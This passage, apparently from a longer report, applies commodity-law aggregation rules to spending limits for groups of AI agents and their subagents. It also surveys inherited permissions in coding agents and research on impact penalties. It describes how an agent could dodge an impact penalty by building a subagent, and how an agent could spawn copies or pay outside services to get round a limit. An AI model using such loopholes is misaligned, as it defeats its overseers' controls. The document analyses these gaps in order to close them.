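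The weak point is that the bank may not know it should add the transactions together. Deposits into one account reveal the connection, but exchanges of small notes for large ones at three branches may not, if nobody asks whose money it is. A company has less excuse with its own software agents, because it can record on whose behalf each of them acts, but its logs may omit this. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses another developer's add-on to call an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call but not who asked for it. They prove that if every relevant record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agents complied, however many events it contains. For a group budget, one such field is the grant of authority behind each purchase.

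### Subagents with the same authority as their parent

An AI agent that starts a subagent usually keeps all of its own authority, unlike a manager who gives an assistant half of a 500-dollar budget and has 250 dollars left. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AuthorityLens*, a study of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes that require authority, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. For 13 configurations of the three products, they worked out which participants (the main agent, a subagent, the human user or an AI reviewer) could bring about each outcome.

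For each outcome, they looked for the smallest group of participants that could bring it about and in which a given participant was necessary. If $d(p,x)$ is the size of that group for participant $p$ and outcome $x$, the participant's score is

$$a(p) = \frac{1}{599}\sum_x \frac{1}{d(p,x)}.$$

For each of 599 outcomes, a participant gets 1 if it can achieve the outcome alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, and 0 if it cannot help. Its score is the average. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the main agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user, so its score is $(318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764$. The score is the same in the mode that sends requests to an AI reviewer instead. With full access, the agent can achieve all 599 outcomes alone, so its score is 1.000.

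A subagent that Codex starts has the same score as its parent in all three modes, and the parent's score does not fall. Chen and colleagues call this replication. If Mr Costa's 24 agents ran on Codex with full access, each could by itself achieve every outcome on the list. Adding an agent lowers the others' scores only if they need its cooperation. In Gemini CLI's most permissive mode, switching on an AI reviewer cut the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer scored 0.450.

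Subagents' names turned out to be a poor guide to their authority. OpenCode's Explore subagent, meant for looking around a codebase, scored 0.896, the same as the main agent, because it could run any command in the shell, the text interface to the operating system. Gemini CLI's help agent scored zero. On these results, a company deciding which subagents to count should look at what each can do, and should not leave out an "explorer" because it is supposed only to read.

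The scores have two limitations for this purpose. They show whether an agent can do something but not how often it does so, so the main agent's score is the same with one subagent or a thousand. Chen and colleagues also count every reviewer as a separate participant, even if it is careless or closely resembles the agent it reviews, so a model reviewed by a copy of itself would appear to have been genuinely checked.

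### What products pass down and what they cap

The vendors' documentation largely agrees with these measurements. Anthropic's page on subagents in Claude Code, its coding agent, explains that they inherit the main conversation's tools, with some exceptions, and its permission mode, which determines which actions need approval. A user can give a subagent fewer tools. But if the main conversation skips permission prompts, so does the subagent, even if its own definition sets a stricter mode. If a user answers a background subagent's request with a permission that lasts for the rest of the session, that permission applies to the whole session, not only to the subagent that asked.

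Codex is similar. A new subagent inherits the parent's sandbox, which restricts what its commands can reach, and any looser settings the user has chosen during the session, according to OpenAI's *Subagents* (June 2026). It may also receive the parent's whole conversation by default, according to *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's user forum. In Gemini CLI, a subagent gets all the parent session's tools unless its definition lists particular ones, according to Google's *Subagents*.

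The products differ more in how many subagents they allow. These are the default limits:

| Product | Layers of subagents | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 running at once |
| Codex (June 2026) | 1 | 6 agent threads open at once |
| OpenAI's programming interface | No fixed limit | 3 active at once across the whole tree |
| Gemini CLI | 1 | 30 turns and 10 minutes for each subagent |

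The third row comes from OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, which is for developers who build products on OpenAI's models. The interface gives each subagent a path, such as "/root/reviewer/tester", that shows which agent started it. Every path leads back to the same root, so the paths provide the kind of record an aggregation rule needs.

Most of these caps stop a sudden flood of agents from overloading computers or running up bills, but do little to limit what a group does over a day. Claude Code has no cap on the total number of subagents in a session. If 20 run at once and each takes five minutes to place an order, 240 subagents can each place one in an hour. The cap of 20 also has gaps, because resuming a finished subagent does not trigger the check, and some other features that start agents have their own limits. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, puts the maximum at a thousand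 copies in a single run.

One addition to Codex comes closer to a group budget. In June 2026 a contributor to its code, rka-oai (2026), added settings for a token budget that all agent threads in a run share. (Tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write.) In the example, the budget is 100,000 tokens, and a token that a model reads counts a tenth as much as one it writes. If one agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 30,000, it uses 50,000, half the group's budget. However, tokens measure computing, and an agent can place a very expensive order using very few of them.

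Agents increasingly decide when to delegate. Codex used to start subagents only when the user asked. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan 2026) describes a newer "proactive" mode, in which Codex may start them whenever the system judges that delegation would help. The caps and the sandbox still apply. In the terms of section 3.15, the user now gives the agent a general authority to appoint subagents instead of approving each appointment. This makes it harder for the user to claim that a particular subagent acted without permission, which is a good reason to set the group's budget before switching the mode on.

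### What developers ask of their models

Developers also train models to follow written principles, some of which cover delegation. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to relate to the agents it directs as an operator or user relates to Claude. Claude should treat what these subagents send back as information to weigh, not as orders. If an agent passes on an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that somebody approved, and authority to approve cannot grow as it passes down a chain. Anthropic builds part of this into Claude Code, where no message from an agent can count as the user's approval.

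Anthropic also points out in the constitution that copies with the same weights make highly correlated choices, so a consistent mistake compounds. It asks Claude not to collude in unsafe behaviour with other AIs, including copies of itself, and not to go along with a group of agents drifting towards something its principals would not want.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The September 2025 version allowed a model to delegate to subagents, including copies of itself, only if the agreed scope of its task clearly permitted delegation and the model was confident the subagents would stay within that scope. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. By that standard, a model that started extra subagents to get around a spending limit would be at fault even if each subagent technically complied with the limit.

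Such principles help most where the rules leave a gap, because a model that follows the purpose of a limit might not exploit the gap. They can't replace a count of what all the subagents have used, since each subagent usually can't see the others' use. Soldani similarly distinguishes instructions, which are advisory, from permissions, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which the system enforces.

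### Four test cases for the boundary

The company still needs to decide how to treat things its agents use that are not obviously subagents. A workable rule is to count an act against the company's limit if the actor used the company's money or credentials, or if the company's agent ordered the act, regardless of what the actor is called.

Suppose a purchasing agent writes a short program that places 40 orders of 20 dollars each. The program is a tool with no judgment of its own, so all 800 dollars count as the agent's spending. But the agent may have made only one tool call, to run the program, and a check on its calls would register one act. The check therefore has to be at the point of payment. AuthorityLens illustrates the problem with OpenCode, whose planning mode stops the main agent from editing files with the usual editing tool but still lets it change them through shell commands.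 The planning mode allowed all 537 outcomes that the ordinary mode did. A single tool call can also start many subagents. Codex has a tool that starts one for every row of a spreadsheet, so calling it on a sheet of 300 suppliers would start 300 subagents.

A scheduled job can outlive the agent that created it. If an agent sets up a job on Friday to reorder gloves every Monday and its session then ends, the orders should still count as acts of the delegation tree that created the job, just as a company still pays a standing order after the clerk who arranged it has left. They use up the budget of the day the job spends the money. Such jobs are easy to lose track of. In Claude Code, a command can keep running after the subagent that started it has ended its turn, and Soldani warns that a scheduled routine runs with every credential the user has connected. When an agent creates a job, the company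 should therefore record whose authority it runs on and when it expires. If Mr Costa withdraws his grant, the job should stop along with the agents.

Suppose a company's agent pays an outside research service 50 dollars for a report on pump prices, and the service's own AI agents spend 30 dollars of this on data. The company should count 50 dollars against the budget. Adding the 30 would count the same money twice, and the service chose how to do the work, much as an independent contractor does. But suppose the company limits its agents to 100 marketing emails a day, and one of them pays a service 20 dollars to send 2,000. All 2,000 count against the email limit because the agent ordered them, and the 20 dollars count against the budget. Otherwise any agent could avoid a limit by paying a service to act for it. If the agent gives the service the company's card details, whatever the service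 buys with the card counts too.

But the company may not be able to see these acts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation can govern every agent in its own system, but not the agents of other organisations that its own agents deal with. The company could cap the service's spending with a prepaid card and make reports on the number of emails a condition of payment. Product labels don't help to identify which agents are outside the company's own system. Gemini CLI, for example, can delegate tasks to "remote subagents", which may run on another organisation's computers and, despite the name, may be closer to contractors.

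Suppose a company's software agent pays a freelancer 80 dollars to collect pumps from a warehouse. Because the software is not a legal person, his contract is with the company, assuming the agent ordered the work in the company's name. The 80 dollars count toward the budget, but what he spends on petrol does not unless the company repays it. If he also pays 400 dollars for the pumps and the company reimburses him, the total is 480 dollars. The same reasoning applies to the couriers at the bank, whose transactions count for the café because they are made on its behalf, whether or not the couriers are its employees. If the freelancer crashes on the way, the company may well not be liable, but that does not affect the budget.

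Unlike a script, a human can also refuse. But if a rule requires two independent approvals and the agent hires a person to give the second one, pays him for each approval and decides which documents he sees, his approval is not independent. He has every reason to agree and little information that would lead him to object. The second approver should be someone whom the agent can neither appoint nor dismiss, and who can check the invoice with the supplier directly.

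## Exempting independent members and dividing the allowance

An approver whom the agent cannot appoint or dismiss can be independent of it, even if both work for one company. Companies with a common owner can be independent too, and a rule that ignores this groups too many companies together. Suppose Mr Costa's employer owns 12 percent of a chain of clinics, which has its own buyer and its own purchasing agent. If the pump limit groups companies at 10 percent ownership, as the US commodity rule does, the two share a limit of 1,000 pumps a month. If the clinics buy 700 in the first week, Mr Costa, who has never seen their orders, may buy only 300 for the rest of the month. If he orders his usual 600, his employer breaches a limit that it had no practical way to monitor.

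In comments to the CFTC, the futures industry group FIA called such cases "false positives" and asked for a higher threshold. The CFTC kept 10 percent because nobody had shown that another figure would work better. It relies on exemptions for companies that trade separately.

### The conditions for separately run companies

The CFTC first proposed stricter rules for majority owners, who would have had to apply for an exemption and wait for a decision with no deadline. It dropped the stricter rules after commenters described parent companies that own all of a subsidiary but take no part in its daily business. An owner with a stake of any size can now be exempt if it meets five conditions and files a notice. The CFTC reasoned that owners distort prices by controlling trades, and that an owner and a subsidiary that meet the conditions are little more able to act together than two unrelated people.

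Neither company may know the other's trading decisions. Knowing the other's total at the end of the day is usually harmless, but watching its position build up in real time might not be, because traders would probably react to it.

The two companies must also use separately developed and independent trading systems. The CFTC defines a trading system as one that determines when to trade and in which direction. A platform that only places orders doesn't count, so both companies may use the same platform if neither can see the other's trades on it. They may also buy the same off-the-shelf trading software, as long as they cannot use it to coordinate indirectly. The CFTC was concerned about firms that each know the others run the same system with the same settings.

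Each company needs written procedures that keep the other from seeing its trades, and these must provide for separate physical locations. Locked doors with restricted access generally meet that requirement, but giving the traders their own desks does not. Better Markets doubted that such barriers work and cited research finding that they often fail inside financial conglomerates.

The companies may not share employees who control trading. Lawyers, accountants and compliance staff can work for both if they take no part in trading decisions. Researchers are a harder case, because the CFTC treats a trader who regularly follows someone else's suggestions as evidence that the other person controls the account. Under the last condition, risk managers may see both companies' trades, even in real time, but may not show one company's trades to the other's traders.

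A minority shareholder may be unable to find out how a company trades, so an owner has to vouch for the company only to the extent that the owner knows, or should know, what the company does.

The notice describes the circumstances, and a senior officer certifies that the company meets the conditions. The notice takes effect when filed. An owner that qualifies but forgets to file has five business days to do so from when it should have noticed the omission. If it files in that time, it has broken the filing rule but not the position limit. An owner that wrongly believed it qualified gets no such relief, even if it acted in good faith.

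Senator Carl Levin objected that if the notices took effect immediately, it would be virtually impossible for the CFTC to check the claims in time. The CFTC told its staff to monitor the notices for warning signs, such as newly created subsidiaries or trading patterns that suggest coordination.

But companies do not file the notices, as the CFTC confirmed in May 2026, when it called its own estimates of the paperwork hypothetical. Under the staff's current relief, a company has to file only if the CFTC or an exchange asks, and then within five business days, according to Ropes & Gray. FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG had argued that regular filing would bring substantial costs with "no discernible benefit" to the regulator. That may be true of most notices, but without them the staff must already suspect a company before they ask for its reasons, so Levin's objection is stronger now than when he made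 it.

### Independent account controllers

A second exemption covers banks, insurers, fund operators and similar firms that let someone outside the firm, called an independent account controller, trade for their clients. The controller must make all trading decisions without the firm's day-to-day direction. The firm keeps only the control it needs to supervise properly. If the firm and the controller are affiliates, they must also keep their trading data apart, use separate trading systems and market those systems separately.

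Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts and a bank has three independent controllers that each hold 800 for its clients. The bank does not have to combine these positions, which total 2,400. But the limit also applies to each controller's total across all the accounts it runs. If one of them also holds 400 contracts for an insurer, its total is 1,200 and it is over the limit, although neither the bank nor the insurer is.

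The exemption does not apply in the "spot month", when a contract for physical goods comes due, so the bank then has to count all 2,400. A large combined position is most dangerous in that month because traders can demand delivery and the supply of deliverable goods is limited.

### Does a shared limit force companies to coordinate?

The industry's best objection was that grouping can create the coordination the regulator wants to prevent. An earlier version of the rule, which the CFTC adopted in 2011 and a court later struck down, had no general exemption for separately run companies. The lawyer Paul Pantano said that companies that owned a joint venture would have to coordinate their trading with it by dividing the limit and reporting their positions together, even if all of them traded mainly to protect themselves against price changes (reported in Flanagan, 2011, *Aggrieved Over Aggregation*).

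The CFTC replied that few traders come near the limits, and that those who do can comply with little contact. A parent with three subsidiaries could allow each of them 30 percent of the limit and collect their positions at the close of business. With a limit of 1,000 contracts, each subsidiary gets 300 and the remaining 100 are a cushion. If all three exceed their allowance by 30 contracts on the same day, the total is 990, still within the limit.

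Dividing the allowance works well for companies that can accept fixed shares, because they only have to agree on one number in advance and don't need to know what the others are trading. It works less well if one subsidiary needs 500 contracts in a month when the others need none, because the three then have to discuss their plans. The CFTC accepted part of the objection, acknowledging that grouping majority-owned companies with no possibility of exemption could make them monitor one another's trades and damage structures that exist to keep them independent.

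A shared pool is worse in this respect. If the clinics and Mr Costa draw on the same 1,000 pumps, each can work out from the remaining balance how much the other has bought.

### Independence tests for AI instances

The CFTC's conditions can be turned into questions about two AI instances:

| Condition for companies | Question about two instances | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No shared staff who control trading | Do they have separate principals? | Mr Costa and a colleague each run one for the same company |
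| No knowledge of each other's decisions | Do they work without shared memory or messages? | Both read and write the same file of notes |
| Separately developed trading systems | Do they have separate instructions? | The vendor's built-in prompt tells both when to buy |
| Written procedures and locked doors | Do they have separate credentials? | One password opens both agents' order histories |
| Risk managers may see both sides' trades | Can a monitor see both without informing either? | The monitor sends each agent a summary of the other's orders |

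The 24 agents that Mr Costa started fail the first question, so giving each its own password and a different prompt would not get any of them a new 500-dollar allowance.

Two hospitals that use the same vendor's agent have separate principals, so the other questions matter more for them. The vendor may store lessons from all its customers' sessions in a common memory, and one hospital's agent could then learn what the other has been buying. Even if each hospital writes its own instructions, the vendor may add a line telling every agent to order early when stocks fall. The vendor has then chosen the timing for both, and in the CFTC's terms the hospitals share a trading system. A shared payment tool is more like the platform that only places orders.

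Instructing an agent not to open the other hospital's files is like seating two traders at separate desks, and withholding the password is like locking a door between them. An examiner can test the separation by having one agent try to read the other's files, which is easier than finding out what two traders said to each other in private.

These questions are about information and control, and copies can act alike without sharing either. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy similarly warned the CFTC in 2014 that companies with one owner could unintentionally coordinate through off-the-shelf algorithms. Passing the tests is therefore a good reason to give an agent's principal its own budget, but two agents that pass could still make the same mistake at the same time.

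### One model, many customers

The two concerns conflict when one model serves thousands of unrelated customers. Suppose 5,000 companies use the same purchasing agent, each with a limit of 500 dollars a day, for a total of 2.5 million dollars. If a regulator replaced the separate limits with one shared daily budget of that amount, a single customer with a large project could spend 2 million dollars by noon, leaving the other 4,999 with about 100 dollars each.

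Separate limits protect customers from one another but do not reveal a fault in the model their agents share. If the same forged invoice fools the agents at 5,000 companies and each company pays 400 dollars, the forger collects 2 million dollars without any company exceeding its limit.

It makes more sense to count spending separately for each customer and to count the model's faults across all customers. A rule could require the developer to block a type of invoice once, say, ten customers have confirmed losses from it. Each customer's loss would then help to protect the others, whereas under a shared budget each customer's spending would leave less for the others. The developer is well placed to collect the necessary reports for a model that it hosts.

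Commodity law also has a precedent for when purchases should count towards the vendor as well. A broker does not have to count a customer's account as its own if someone else directs the trading, the broker keeps only the control it needs for supervision, and decisions for the account are independent of those for the broker's other accounts. A vendor is in a similar position if its customers decide what to buy and when, but if it sets the timing through its own instructions, it is closer to an account controller, which has one limit across all its clients.

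The spot-month exception suggests a way to keep such a limit from interfering with ordinary business. A government could leave each hospital supplier with its own pump limit in normal months, and cap total purchases by one vendor's agents only during a declared shortage.

### Equal shares or an agreed plan

Members that do not qualify for an exemption must share one allowance. For controlled groups of companies, the Internal Revenue Code splits the $250,000 credit on retained profits equally unless Treasury regulations permit a different split. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, allows unequal shares if every member consents by ticking a box on a tax form. Under an equal split, three companies would get $83,333 each. If one needs $200,000, the three can agree to give it that much and leave the other two with $25,000 each.

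The plan stays in force from year to year but ends if a company joins or leaves the group. The shares are then equal until all the members agree on a new plan. This default protects a newcomer, because the older members cannot agree among themselves to leave it with nothing. It also gives the newcomer bargaining power, since a fourth company could refuse every plan and keep its quarter of the allowance, $62,500, even if it had no use for it.

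A delegation tree can gain and lose members every few minutes, so a plan that lapsed with each change would be useless. A subsidiary may have outside shareholders who lose something when it gives up its share of the allowance, but a subagent has no owners of its own, so it doesn't need a veto. The principal can set the plan and change it at will.

*Agent Contracts* describes three methods. The principal can divide the budget equally when it does not know how hard the tasks are, divide it in proportion to their estimated difficulty, or have the agents make requests to a coordinator, which caps them so that nobody claims too much. All three can hold back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent, for unexpected costs. If the budget is $B$, the reserve is $R$ and agent $j$'s task has estimated difficulty $w_j$, the proportional share is

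$$b_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\,(B - R).$$

Current models are not very good at dividing an allowance into shares. *R^3-Bench* (2026) gave models sets of problems to solve on one shared budget. When the budget was tight, most models missed problems they would have solved with a better allocation, mainly because they had used too much of the budget on others. The models could track the remaining budget and change their allocation, but many kept to their original plan.

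### What fixed shares cost

Suppose ten agents share 500 units and each gets a fixed 50. One needs 80 and the other nine need 10 each. Together they need only 170 units, about a third of the budget, but the first agent falls 30 units short while the others leave 360 unused. As *Global Coherence* points out, an agent with a fixed quota cannot borrow what another has left over.

In general, if agent $i$ needs $n_i$ and has a fixed share $s_i$, the unmet need is

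$$\sum_i \max(0,\; n_i - s_i),$$

which can be positive even when the total need is far below the budget.

A reserve solves the problem in this example. If the principal holds back 50 units, each agent starts with 45 and the first can draw the 35 it lacks from the reserve. If two agents need 80, the reserve covers one of them and leaves 15 units for the other, which needs 35 more. *Agent Contracts* addresses this by returning unused units to the pool when an agent finishes. When the first small task ends, 35 units return to the pool and the second large task can continue. The second agent has to wait until then, which may matter if it is halfway through an urgent order.

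Dividing an allowance into small shares can also waste it when a task needs a minimum amount to achieve anything. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) found this with four components of the software that runs a single agent. An equal split of the trial runs available for improving them brought no significant gain. Putting half as many runs into the most promising component alone raised the agent's success on simulated household tasks from about 64 to 76 percent. Concentrating the runs did not help in a second test on online shopping. The result is only an analogy because these were parts of one agent, but a principal with many agents can also give each too little to finish anything.

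### The risk of an open pool

The simplest alternative is first come, first served. The agent that needs 80 units takes them, and nobody has to estimate anything. But if another agent gets stuck in a loop and uses 5 units on every retry, it will exhaust all 500 after 100 retries and leave the other agents with nothing.

Agents can use up a shared allowance even when none of them malfunctions. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of paid requests to an outside service. Each agent does better at its own task by using the service freely, and none has a reason to save requests for the others. Telling the agents to be considerate is a weak remedy because those that hold back lose out to those that don't.

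The order in which subagents ask for units can also matter more than the value of their work. Khan tested three subagents that shared 60 units and each had to reserve an estimated 31 before starting. Only the first to ask could start, since two reservations would have come to 62. Equal shares of 20 would have let none of them start. With shares of 33, all three ran and used only 69 units in total. Cautious estimates therefore understate how much work a pool can support.

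A mixed scheme avoids most of these problems. The principal guarantees every agent a small amount, puts the rest in a pool and caps what any one agent can take. The table compares the methods for the ten agents sharing 500 units. In the agreed plan, the large task gets 140 units and each small task gets 40.

| Method | Agent that needs 80 | Most that one runaway agent can use |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of 50 | 30 short | 50 |
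| Agreed plan | Has enough | 140 on the large task, 40 on a small one |
| First come, first served | Has enough if it asks in time | 500 |
| 10 guaranteed, a pool of 400, at most 100 for each agent | Has enough unless several others run away first | 100 |

The cap of 100 has to cover an agent together with any subagents it starts.

### Weighing the two errors

Someone who writes an aggregation rule can err by grouping independent members or by separating connected ones. Suppose that two buyers have a probability $p$ of really acting as one. Treating connected buyers as separate does harm $S$, and grouping independent buyers does harm $G$. Grouping is the better choice when $pS$ is greater than $(1-p)G$, which is the same as

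$$p > \frac{G}{G+S}.$$

For the pumps, treating two connected buyers as separate might cause a shortage that costs hospitals 900,000 dollars, while wrongly grouping two independent buyers might cost them 100,000 dollars in delayed orders. The government should then group the buyers if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that they are connected. For a limit on marketing emails, the same errors might cost 1,000 and 9,000 dollars, respectively, so the government should group senders only if it is at least 90 percent sure that they are connected. These amounts are invented, and real estimates would be rough, but they would still show which error is more important to avoid.

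A cheap exemption lowers the threshold. The CFTC estimated that an exemption notice for a separately run company takes 20 hours of work, or 3,200 dollars at the wage it assumed. If independent pump buyers can leave the group for that amount, $G$ falls from 100,000 to 3,200 dollars and the threshold falls from 10 percent to about 0.4 percent. Even if half of the connected buyers leave by filing false notices, so that grouping prevents only half of the harm, the threshold is still below 1 percent. This strongly supports grouping widely at first and then exempting independent members, as long as they receive the exemption before they need it.

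For AI agents the exemption could cost much less than 3,200 dollars, because software can report which principal, instructions, memory and credentials each instance uses. But a company that wants a second budget will soon learn to create a second set of credentials, at almost no cost. Conditions therefore deserve the most weight when an evader cannot meet them without giving up the benefit of evasion. For example, a company that had to hand control of the second agent to someone who can refuse the company's orders would lose the second budget.

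## Writing the group into a safety specification

Mr Costa's employer has decided that all 24 purchasing agents share its limit of 500 dollars a day. The clinics are excluded because they have their own buyer. Someone still has to write this as a specification that a verifier can check. "The agent spends at most 500 dollars a day" fails because each agent could obey it while the 24 together spend 12,000 dollars a day. Research on limiting an AI's side effects shows that subtler specifications can fail for the same reason.

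### How a subagent escapes an impact penalty

Nobody can list everything that an AI should leave alone while it does its job. Some researchers therefore add an impact measure, which is a penalty for changing the world too much. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise an agent for changing what it could achieve. The designer picks several auxiliary goals, which the agent does not actually pursue. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the score the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and from then on did its best to achieve that goal. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

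$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a)=\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus a multiple of this penalty. If one auxiliary goal is to own pumps, a purchasing agent might be able to get 100 by its usual means and 900 with the password to the company's main bank account. Taking the password would then incur a penalty of 800, even if the agent has no interest in pumps. The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that hides from people who want to switch it off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost.

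Stuart Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that an agent can avoid this penalty by building a second agent. In his first worked example, in *Appendix*, a robot called A earns its reward when any robot stands on a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Any robot that enters an alcove along the corridor gains the power to teleport. To prevent this, the designer sets the auxiliary goal as standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

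If each turn of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 percent, the red button is worth 0.73 to A when A is two squares from an alcove and 0.81 when A is one square away. A therefore incurs a penalty of about 0.08 for stepping towards an alcove. If the penalty has enough weight, A zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from the nearest alcove, as the designer intended.

But A can also assemble a second robot from nearby parts. While it works, A stays two moves from an alcove, and walking there itself is still its quickest way to the red button. Its score on the auxiliary goal remains 0.73, so the penalty is zero. Once the second robot is running, A does nothing. The penalty compares A's action with doing nothing, so it stays at zero. The second robot enters the alcove, teleports to the blue button and collects the reward. A prefers this plan if the walk would take at least three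 turns longer than building the robot.

In this example the second robot happens not to help A reach the red button, but a powerful helper would usually raise A's scores on many auxiliary goals, and the penalty would register that. Armstrong's *In theory* gives a more general construction. A programs the subagent to pursue the real goal, but to dismantle itself if A ever starts to pursue an auxiliary goal. $Q_i$ measures how well A would do if it went on to pursue goal $i$, in which case the subagent would dismantle itself at once and leave A where it would have been without it. So $Q_i(s,\text{build}) = Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ for every $i$, and the whole sum is zero. The subagent keeps running because A never actually pursues an auxiliary goal.

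Armstrong acknowledges that building the subagent is the part most open to criticism, since A must avoid the penalty at every step. A half-finished robot that A could still program for any purpose would add to A's abilities, so A has to design the program first and build the robot around it. He shows that this works in simple worlds. He also expects a superintelligent AI to manage it in most others, but this is a guess based on the lack of a proof that it's impossible. Even without that guess, the specification is clearly flawed, because the penalty measures A's abilities and leaves out the subagent's.

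### Baselines and measures that escape

The result depends partly on what the penalty compares A's situation with. The formula above uses the stepwise baseline, the world as it would be if A had skipped only its latest action. The alternative is the inaction baseline, the world as it would be if A had never acted. Turner and colleagues prefer the stepwise baseline because, under the inaction baseline, an agent that rescues a vase would be penalized for as long as the vase stayed whole. But Armstrong explains in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that a subagent defeats every impact measure under the stepwise baseline, because A only has to stand still after creating the subagent.

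Under the inaction baseline, A cannot reset the comparison by doing nothing, and measures that do not refer to a particular agent avoid the loophole. One such measure is Armstrong's "twenty billion questions", which compares a huge number of facts about the world with what they would have been if the AI had never acted. If a subagent changes one of these facts, the penalty is the same as if A had changed it.

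Attainable utility refers to a particular agent, so the inaction baseline only partly repairs it. The subagent is not allowed to press the red button, but it is allowed to gain the power to teleport. The limit on what A is able to do has become a much weaker limit on what the subagent actually does. Some other measures penalise an agent only for losing options. These are less vulnerable because, as Armstrong finds, subagents let an agent become stronger than its penalty allows, but not weaker.

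One reader replied under Armstrong's post that the designer can still penalize A for building the subagent. To calculate the penalty, the designer can look several turns ahead, assuming A does nothing more, and include an auxiliary goal that any active subagent would achieve, such as putting the world into any state other than the one before the subagent was built. The subagent's activity then shows up as a change. Armstrong agrees that looking ahead this way effectively turns the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists.

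But he adds that the penalty for building a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for other ways of doing the job. If A would incur a penalty of 5 by doing the work itself and 2 by building a subagent, it will build the subagent. An intelligent subagent can adjust the measured quantities more finely than most of A's other actions could, so building one may well incur the smaller penalty. Both points seem right. The loophole can incur a penalty, but a penalty method that discourages it in one world may make it the option with the lowest penalty in another.

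### Why "subagent" is hard to define

The obvious repair is to add the subagent's abilities to A's, but this requires a definition of a subagent. In the same exchange, Armstrong called defining one "a very tricky unsolved problem (which I feel is unsolvable)". To measure what a subagent could achieve, the designer has to ask what would happen if it decided to head for the red button. Armstrong compares this to asking what would happen if a rolling boulder decided to turn south. A program keeps a simple robot on its path just as momentum does a boulder, so it is unclear why the question makes sense for the robot but not for the boulder.

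A may not need a second machine. It can disable its own ability to turn and then walk straight past the red button, so that it correctly counts as unable to reach the button.

The group also can't be defined by control alone, because A may be able to reduce its penalty by giving up control of the subagent. If A could give the subagent orders, everything the subagent could do on command would count among A's own abilities and could raise the penalty. An aggregation rule that covers only the agents A can direct would miss a subagent that A has deliberately released. The group therefore has to include whatever a member starts, even if the member can no longer stop it.

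These problems are less serious for a spending limit. The money that leaves an account is a fact about the world, like the answers to the twenty billion questions, so nobody has to work out what the agents could have bought. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) also avoids a definition by treating subagents as new physical processes that an agent can create. In its example, an agent running a car factory can build a second assembly line with a controller that obeys or ignores a stop signal. The model only has to predict whether the second line will keep producing cars after the signal.

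### The rule for a group

The group begins with the agents that the principal starts. If a member starts another agent, directs it, or makes a copy of itself, the other agent is a member too. Members still count after their sessions end. Let $G_t$ be everyone who has belonged to the group by time $t$ in the current budget period, $E_i(t)$ the acts that member $i$ has begun by then, and $c(e)$ the charge for act $e$. The rule is

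$$\sum_{i\in G_t}\;\sum_{e\in E_i(t)} c(e)\;\le\; B \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

In Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed-safety proposal, the specification evaluates one policy $\pi$ together with a world model $m$. For a group, it has to evaluate all the members' policies together with $m$.

Because the condition must hold for every $t$, the agents cannot satisfy it by spending 900 dollars by noon, returning 400 dollars of goods by evening and reporting a total of 500.

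Each of the three verbs closes a different loophole. Without "starts", an agent could launch a subagent and let it act on its own. Without "directs", it could use an idle agent that a colleague had started. Without "copies", it could save its own files and have them launched elsewhere. "Copies" covers only copying done by a member, so an unrelated firm running the same model stays outside the group.

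The rule should limit what "directs" covers. An outside research service with its own principal does not join the group, although its fee and any emails a member orders from it still count. The rule should also let an agent leave the group. If the company hands an agent over to the clinics, and they take charge of its money and instructions, its later purchases should count with theirs.

Members also have to inherit the limit. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes "constraint drift", in which a constraint still appears in the first prompt but no longer affects the action that matters, because agents have summarised and delegated the work in between. It proposes keeping constraints as signed records, passing them down with each delegation, and checking them before critical actions.

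### What the world model must include

A world model for this rule has to represent starting a new agent as an event. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this with an explicit "spawn" action and a list of the code, weights or prompt of every active subagent. Every spawned agent has to meet the same conditions as its parent, including the condition on any agents it spawns, so that agents remain corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or shut them down. A budget can pass down a delegation tree in the same way.

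The model also has to include acts that finish late. Suppose an agent sends a payment of 300 dollars and gets no reply. The software treats the payment as failed and returns the 300 dollars to the budget, and another agent spends it. Then the first payment goes through, and the group has spent 600 dollars on a budget of 300. Zhu and Wang point out that no waiting time is long enough to rule this out. The model therefore needs a state for payments that may have gone through, and has to count them against the budget until the payment system confirms whether they did.

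The final bill from an outside service may also exceed the estimate. Zhu and Wang require each act to have a maximum charge that the software can enforce. They also assume that every protected act passes through a gateway that checks it. If an agent has a payment card that bypasses the gateway, the proof does not cover anything it buys with that card.

### What the verifier must prove

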